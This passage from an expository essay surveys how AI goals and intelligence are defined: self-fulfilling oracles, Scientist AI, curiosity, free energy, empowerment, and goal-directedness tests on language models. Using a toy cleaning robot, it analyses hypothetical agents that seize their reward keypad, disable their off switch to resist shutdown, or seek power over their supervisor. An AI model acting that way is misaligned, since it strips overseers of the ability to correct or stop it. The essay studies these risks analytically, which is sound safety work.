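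A predictor can arrive at a self-confirming forecast without anyone intending it. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking a predictor the same question. Each new forecast takes the last one into account, and the answers keep changing until the predictor happens on one that confirms itself. In the founder's case, forecasts that started a little below 0.8 would typically drift down to 0.1.

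*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it at once. Heitzig objects that the founder does read the answer, so it describes a world she isn't in. Bengio and colleagues instead have the predictor estimate what would happen for each answer it might give. Separate software then chooses among the self-fulfilling answers by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate estimates of this kind "remains an open problem".

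Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Write $f(C)$ for the chance of success if the oracle announces the set $C$. The oracle reports the smallest set that satisfies

$$C=\{\,f(C') : C'\subseteq C\,\}$$

The set contains exactly the chances that could result if readers narrowed it down in any way and acted on what was left. Such a set always exists, and it is a single number when the answer has no effect on events. Heitzig also has a simpler version that reports an interval. Suppose the founder's chance would be 0.3 if the oracle gave no answer. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.1, the value that repeated asking would reach.

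The oracle then has nothing left to choose, but the founder never learns that 0.9 was possible. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value would have to cover everything from 0.1 to 0.9, so she would learn very little from it.

### A planner on top

The simplest way to give a predictor a goal is to add a planner, a program that queries it about possible plans and carries out the best one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could do this to Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident. A planner for the keypad robot might query the predictor about the next 100 steps and get forecasts of 98 in reward for seizing the keypad and 80 for cleaning. If it ranks plans by reward, it seizes the keypad, but if it ranks them by rooms cleaned, it leaves the keypad alone and disables the off switch. The predictor's forecasts are equally truthful in both cases, and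 the goal comes entirely from the planner.

Someone could also build the agent by following one of the system's answers. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and getting a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. Bengio proposes having a second copy of the system estimate the harm an answer would do and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. That should catch the obvious cases. But *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building an oracle that helps defenders more than attackers already requires some success at aligning AI with human values, and that access to an oracle is itself a source of power.

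The forum post also questions whether a system can learn causes from data alone. If people always vacuum before a floor looks clean, the data don't prove that vacuuming cleaned it. Someone has to leave the floor alone and see what happens. One commenter replied that an AI can learn a lot by assuming that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio's plan also allows for experiments, which the system would suggest and people would run. This answers the objection in principle, but having people run the experiments is slow. The post predicts that laboratories whose systems explore for themselves will stay ahead, and Genewein and colleagues also see economic pressure to reduce human oversight. This competition is probably the most serious difficulty for Scientist AI, because a safe design does little good if everyone uses a faster one.

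It is less clear whether goals could appear inside the predictor. In a LessWrong comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D argues that a powerful predictor will form hypotheses about itself, and that any systematic error in its picture of the world could produce something equivalent to persistent goals. The 2025 proposal tries to prevent this partly by favoring simpler theories, since a theory with a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe and so gets less weight. That only helps if a shorter, equally accurate theory without the agenda is available, and the proposal calls for more research on this threat.

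### Prediction with a benefit

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen judges each by how close it is to the ordinary concept, how exact, how useful to science and how simple. Prediction does best overall, but the definition based on it counts two people who forecast rain equally well as equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella. It would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent, though many people would say that a system that only predicts isn't fully intelligent.

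(Chen's case against reward is weaker. He argues that it overrates greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow at once when waiting would have earned more. This is true only if the reward is counted step by step. Legg and Hutter add up the whole sequence, so the child who waits scores higher.)

Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit depends on thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Chen accepts that this judgement is subjective, so whether a search for marshmallows is intelligent depends on whether the searcher wants them.

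This definition needs no reward signal, but it does need a goal, which it doesn't specify. If the keypad robot benefits from 1s, seizing the keypad is intelligent under Chen's definition. If it benefits from clean floors, seizing the keypad is a mistake, and disabling the off switch may be clever. Scientist AI would score poorly because its designers have tried to ensure it has nothing to gain. Ma and Narayanan likewise make motivation one of four requirements for intelligence, along with prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. They allow the motivation to come from someone else, so an "uncaring computer algorithm" that follows instructions effectively could qualify.

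### Learning efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the complaint that developers can buy skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can become good at almost any single task without being able to learn another. Chollet therefore measures how much skill a system gains relative to what it was given. Leaving out some weights, the measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks:

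$$\text{intelligence}\;\approx\;\text{average of}\;\;\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalising is difficult when the test differs a lot from the tasks it practised on.

Suppose two cleaning robots both end up satisfying the supervisor 80% of the time on equally difficult tests. Each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 100. The first scores $0.8/20=0.04$ and the second $0.8/110\approx0.007$, so the first is about 5.5 times as intelligent by this measure.

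Chen says this definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that lowers the score when a system needs more experience. His other objections are better. Children learn many things more easily than adults do, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Learning curves can also cross. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast. Which one is the better learner depends on where the teacher stops the test, just as Legg and Hutter's comparison of a quick agent with an explorer depended on the number of cycles.

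The only goal in this formula is the tester's standard of skill. A robot that quickly learns to seize the keypad will look very intelligent if the tester reads the score from the keypad, but not if the tester inspects the floor. Neither result shows what the robot would pursue after the test. A fast learner might pursue clean floors, 1s on a keypad, or nothing in particular.

So a high score on Chollet's measure doesn't support the argument that a system will wirehead, resist shutdown or seek power. It doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, and calling a system safe because its designers tested learning instead of reward is the same kind of mistake. The score does affect how much warning people get. If a robot already has a reason to disable its off switch and can learn how in two attempts instead of fifty, its supervisor has fewer chances to notice.

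### Curiosity

Laurent Orseau designed agents that want only to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds. The entropy-seeking agent wants to be surprised. If it expected a percept $e$ with probability $\xi(e)$, its utility from receiving it is

$$-\log_2 \xi(e)$$

The information-seeking agent wants its beliefs to change. Its utility is the distance between the weights $w$ it gave its hypotheses before the percept and the weights $w'$ it gives them afterwards:

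$$\sum_\nu w'_\nu \log_2 \frac{w'_\nu}{w_\nu}$$

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this distance the Bayesian information gain. In a world without chance, each hypothesis predicts exactly one percept, and the two quantities have the same expected value. Add chance and they come apart, as the keypad shows:

| What the robot watches | Average surprise per entry | Average information gained |
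|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's keypad, known to show 1 with probability 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| Supervisor's keypad, first entry, probability either 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.93 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Seized keypad that always shows 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin | 1 bit | 0 |

In the second row, the robot considers the two probabilities equally likely. Since it only has to find out which one is correct, it can't expect to learn more than 1 bit in total, however many entries it watches, though it can go on being surprised by them forever.

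Neither agent wants a keypad that always shows 1, but the entropy-seeking agent has its own version of wireheading. It would rather watch a coin than the supervisor, and it would prefer a screen of a thousand random black and white dots to either, because the screen provides 1,000 bits per step. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this in a simulated grid where a source of random percepts sits next to the agent's starting point. The entropy-seeking agent stays to watch the noise and never explores, as does a related agent that measures surprise differently. The information-seeking agent ignores the noise and explores the grid. Orseau and Ring's finding that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't consistently use the delusion box therefore applies best to the information-seeking agent.

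An information-seeking robot can have a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose it learns 1 bit from each new room it enters, enters one room per step, and will be switched off by its supervisor after step 10 of a 20-step shift. In a building with 30 rooms, it learns 10 bits if it complies and 19 if it spends one step disabling the switch. If the building has only ten rooms and the robot knows this, it gains nothing by disabling the switch, because it can learn everything by step 10. The real world has far more to learn, so a capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stay on for a very long time.

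A curiosity-driven agent would have a use for telescopes, computers and energy. Its interest in control is limited in one respect, because it can learn nothing more from a thing it fully controls and understands. It might want to keep people around and study them because they are hard to predict, but its goal gives it no reason to ask for their consent. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can be both scientifically valuable and harmful, and stress that Scientist AI neither runs experiments nor desires "new" understanding.

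The 2025 proposal does contain something close to curiosity, though. It includes a program that suggests experiments, and the more information an experiment should yield, the more often the program suggests it. A second check is supposed to reject dangerous experiments. The proposal also warns that a system choosing experiments this way might try to tamper with the source of its information. Unlike Orseau's agents, this program only makes suggestions, so the arrangement's safety depends on who carries them out.

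### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle, which is almost the reverse of the goal of Orseau's agents. It states that anything that organises itself and persists in its environment must keep its free energy low, where free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Active inference is the theory of action that follows from this principle.

Chen repeats the familiar objection that an organism that only minimised surprise would walk into a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing surprising happens in it. Shutdown makes the problem more extreme. A robot watching the keypad accumulates about 14 bits of surprise over 20 steps. If being off adds no surprise, a robot that minimises the total prefers to be off, much as AIXI does when all its rewards are negative.

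Active inference avoids the dark room by building preferences into what the agent expects to observe. A hungry animal expects to eat, so an empty stomach surprises it and it goes to find food. In the usual formula, the agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log_2 \tilde p(o)\big]-\text{expected information gain}$$

The distribution $\tilde p$ describes the observations the agent is built to expect, which are the ones its designer wants it to bring about. The second term gives the agent some of the information-seeking agent's curiosity.

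Suppose the designers of the keypad robot build in the expectation that the keypad shows 1 with probability 0.99, and the robot has nothing left to learn about its supervisor. Cleaning then produces an average surprise of 1.34 bits per step, because each 0 is so unexpected, while a seized keypad produces 0.01 bits. The robot should therefore seize the keypad, as a reward maximiser would. Lowering the expected probability to 0.8, the rate at which honest cleaning produces 1s, doesn't help, because a seized keypad that always shows 1 still produces only 0.32 bits per step, against 0.72 for cleaning.

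A robot that expects to see clean floors has the same weakness, since a photograph of a clean floor taped over its lens meets the expectation. The description no longer mentions reward, but the goal is still about the agent's inputs, so the wireheading argument still applies. The shutdown argument also applies if the built-in expectations include observing its own working motors, because the robot then has a reason to keep them running.

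Reward can also go into the formula directly. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) turn the value $Q(a)$ of each action into a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. The most probable, and so least surprising, action is then the one with the most reward. Over 20 steps, seizing the keypad is worth 18 and cleaning 16, so the robot predicts with a probability of 0.88 that it will seize the keypad. Hayashi and Takahashi use this to argue that AIXI is a case of active inference. It shows at least that the same behaviour can be described in terms of either reward or surprise, so an alignment argument shouldn't depend on which description a designer prefers.

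### Empowerment

An agent can also have control itself as its goal. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the later state $S'$, which is the number of bits that seeing $S'$ reveals about $A$. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions from state $s$. Unlike Turner's definition of power, the formula contains no rewards to average.

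From its corridor, the keypad robot can go to the kitchen, the hall or the storeroom, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. When it is off, it has no choices and its empowerment is 0. If it also held the keypad and could enter either 0 or 1, it would have six possible results and about 2.58 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore try to get the keypad too, but its empowerment doesn't depend on which number the keypad shows.

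Supervision reduces empowerment. Suppose the supervisor sends the robot back to its dock half the time, whatever room it was heading for. Its empowerment then falls from 1.58 bits to 0.79. The robot would gain empowerment by preventing the supervisor from doing this, even if the supervisor always had good reasons. Designers who make empowerment the objective are asking for power-seeking, whereas with most other goals, the claim that an agent will seek power depends on assumptions about what it wants and how far ahead it plans.

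Hayashi and Takahashi go further and argue that universal AI has this drive already. They work with Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\zeta$ for the agent's current mixture of policies. They define a quantity called variational empowerment and show that it equals

$$\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big]+\mathcal{I}$$

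where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\zeta$ still is from $\pi^*$ at each step, $\mathcal{I}$ is the ordinary empowerment, and $q$ is the approximation that the agent is learning. As the agent improves, the distance shrinks to 0 and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment, and that it would seek power from an inner drive as well as for the sake of later reward.

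The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula, because the maximum is over the approximation $q$, not over the places the agent could go. Suppose the robot in the corridor starts with a distance of 0.5 bits. Its variational empowerment is then 1.08 bits, and it rises to 1.58 as the robot learns, only because an error in the estimate is removed. The robot doesn't move or gain any control. Now suppose that being off brings more reward than any room. AIXI would switch itself off, and its ordinary empowerment would drop from 1.58 bits to 0.

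The argument does apply to their example of two regions. One region offers many possible actions and the other few, but both give the same reward in the short term. An agent with an added bonus for empowerment prefers the first region even if the extra actions never lead to more reward, whereas AIXI prefers it only if it expects them to lead to more reward later.

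## Goals attributed from behaviour

Other definitions use a goal inferred from the system's behaviour instead of one fixed in advance. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Newton's laws predict a stone's fall better than any desire we could ascribe to the stone. But a mechanical description of a network that plays go is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

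### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is something that pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible devices, and $M_g$ the same average over agents with different goals. An observer who starts out undecided should then believe

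$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

In one test, an experimenter steered a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons, and the triangle's path was used to judge whether it was a device or an agent. A device here is a table that gives a move for each of 24 situations, defined by the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of $e^{-18.16}$ if it was a device and $e^{-11.31}$ if it was an agent, a ratio of $e^{6.85}$, or about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the triangle moved in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device.

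Whether an agent or a device better explains the triangle's behaviour depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. If each agent had to keep a single goal, a device was the better explanation by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, an agent was the better explanation by an even larger margin.

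The keypad robot is a borderline case, as the thermostat was for Dennett. "Vacuum when the camera shows dirt" and "wants clean floors" are both short descriptions, and they predict much the same behaviour.

### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a method that considers only what a system actually does can mistake such a rock for an agent. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

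*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and another to its right. The mouse moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and trying to go left does so with probability 0.3. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, the two results swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left counts as an agent.

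A thermostat is not an agent by this test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it turns up the cooling as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat a network trained by reinforcement learning the same way, together with its training process. The network usually can't adapt once its parameters are fixed, but training in a different environment would have produced a different network. Language models are harder to classify because a user can tell a model with fixed parameters, in the prompt, that its actions now have different effects. The Apollo and OpenAI experiment on o3 was a test of this general kind, since it changed what the model believed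 its grader rewarded.

### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure with degrees, based on how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$. They consider a set $\Pi_U$ of model policies that pursue $U$ with every level of success and are otherwise as random as possible. For one decision with $n$ options, the score of policy $\pi$ is

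$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\pi'(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\Big]$$

Suppose a mouse can see which of two squares holds the cheese and goes there 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of what the mouse does is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the cheese's location predicts both equally well.

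The utility function that best predicts a system's behaviour may not be the one the system was built to maximise. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching any of four goal squares in a windy grid with a cliff. The policy scored 18.9 when measured against that goal, and about 35 against another utility function found by search. The second score was higher because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicted better.

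Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, has proposed a related definition based on performance instead of prediction. The intelligence of policy $\pi$ relative to a utility function $U$ depends on how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do as well:

$$g(\pi\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\,\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a probability distribution over policies that favours simple ones, and the expectations average over possible environments. If a policy drawn at random from $\xi$ has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as $\pi$, then $\pi$ has 10 bits of intelligence relative to $U$. The reward-minimising version of AIXI comes last on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is highly intelligent on Kosoy's definition relative to the utility function "as little reward as possible". To infer which goal a system has, Kosoy also penalises complex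 utility functions.

### Measurements on language models

Failing at a task may show a lack of ability instead of a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

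In one task, a model had to pick two blocks from a set of up to five and build the tallest possible tower, using a noisy measuring tool as often as it liked. The researchers had already tested how accurately it could measure a block when that was its only job. To take invented lengths, suppose that choosing at random gives a tower of 15 cm, choosing with the accuracy it showed earlier would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3.

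All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. A low score could also reflect a competing goal that the model acquired in training, such as finishing quickly.

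In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b navigate small mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It might have been attracted to keys or assumed that a key in a maze must be useful.

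Behaviour alone can't separate those explanations, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. They trained small programs to extract from it the model's estimates of its own position and the goal's. The resulting map was coarse, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some wrong moves may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal.

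### The coherence argument

According to the coherence argument, we can know before measuring anything that a sufficiently capable system will act as if it maximises expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out in three premises:

- An agent that violates any of the four conditions of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) will accept a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose.
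- Artificial general intelligence won't be exploitable in this way, because developers will work to make it competent.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Transitivity is the easiest case. Suppose a robot prefers the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the storeroom and the storeroom to the kitchen, and will pay a penny to move to a room it prefers. After three moves, it is back where it started and has spent three pence.

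Bales finds no such argument for continuity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C violates continuity if it won't accept even the tiniest risk of C for a chance of A. It might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and still pay a penny when the risk is 0.01%. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, and Bales doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it. The gap matters for safety. A robot that puts obeying its off switch ahead of any amount of cleaning violates continuity, and nobody has shown that trades could exploit it for that. (Elliott Thornley argues that completeness lacks an exploitation argument too, though Bales suspects it has one.)

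*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports another of Bales's objections, that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have large drawbacks for an agent and only limited benefits. An agent with limited computing power may do better by some other method.

Rohin Shah's objection applies even if every capable system maximises expected utility. Shah uses the point Turner made about humanity, that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. The robot that lost three pence may have wanted exactly that sequence of trades. A forum reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarises the reasoning that because some behaviour isn't goal-directed, maximising some utility function can't be enough to make behaviour goal-directed. The reply accepts this but argues that it misses an important connection between utility maximisation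 and goal-directedness.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, though a weaker one than logical implication. Levine gives two reasons to expect pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. Competition eliminates agents that lose resources by trading in circles, and reinforcement learning scores agents on a numerical objective. These are good reasons to expect trained systems to have goals, but they rest on facts about competition and training, and the theorem adds little. They also don't identify the goal, which may differ from the reward used in training. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to agents with goals about the future, and coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent has such goals.

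Another way to answer Shah is to restrict which utility functions count. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude a system's own actions from what its goal may be about, and Kosoy penalises complex functions. Under such restrictions, some systems have no goal worth attributing, so finding that a system has one is informative.

### What the robot's record leaves open

While the robot can't reach the keypad, it gets a 1 only when the supervisor is satisfied with the floor. "Maximises reward" and "cleans rooms" then predict the same actions, so observing more cleaning can't distinguish between them.

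MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect one quantity only through another, the agent looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate quantity as towards the final one. The robot affects its reward only through the floor, so even a pure reward maximiser would score at least as high for some goal about floors as for any goal about reward. When the robot can reach the keypad, it has a second way to affect its reward, and the result no longer applies.

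A tester therefore needs situations in which the hypotheses disagree:

| Situation | Maximises reward | Cleans rooms | Device that vacuums any dirt it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad out of reach | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
| Robot learns that the supervisor will now enter 1 for dirty floors | Leaves the dirt | Cleans | Cleans |
| Keypad in reach, 100 steps left | Seizes the keypad | Cleans | Cleans |
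| Keypad out of reach, shutdown due at step 10 of 20, robot can disable the switch | Disables the switch | Disables the switch | Cleans until switched off |

One hypothesis now predicts wireheading, and two predict that the robot will resist shutdown. The test in the second row can identify a reward maximiser without letting the robot near the keypad, if the robot believes what it learns about the supervisor.

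Suppose the tester considers "maximises reward" and "cleans rooms" equally likely, and that under either hypothesis the robot takes its best action 90% of the time. A hundred steps of cleaning with the keypad out of reach leave the odds at 1 to 1. If the robot then cleans when it could have seized the keypad, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of "cleans rooms".

But those odds hold only if the tester knows what the robot believes. A reward maximiser also does better by cleaning if it expects one attempt in five to fail and expects no reward after a failure. Levine points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Working out the robot's beliefs is easier if its goal is known. If a robot known to maximise reward seizes the keypad only when more than 18 steps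 remain, it must put its chance of success at about 90%, by the same arithmetic as in the wireheading argument. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that uses switching points like this to reconstruct an agent's model of cause and effect.

When both the goal and the beliefs are unknown, repeating the test helps very little. If half of all reward maximisers would expect one in five attempts to seize the keypad to fail, a single choice to clean raises the odds for "cleans rooms" only to 1.8 to 1. Further cleaning never raises the odds above 2 to 1, because that half would keep cleaning too. To learn more, the tester has to convince the robot that seizing the keypad would work, or find a way to read its expectations from its internal activity.
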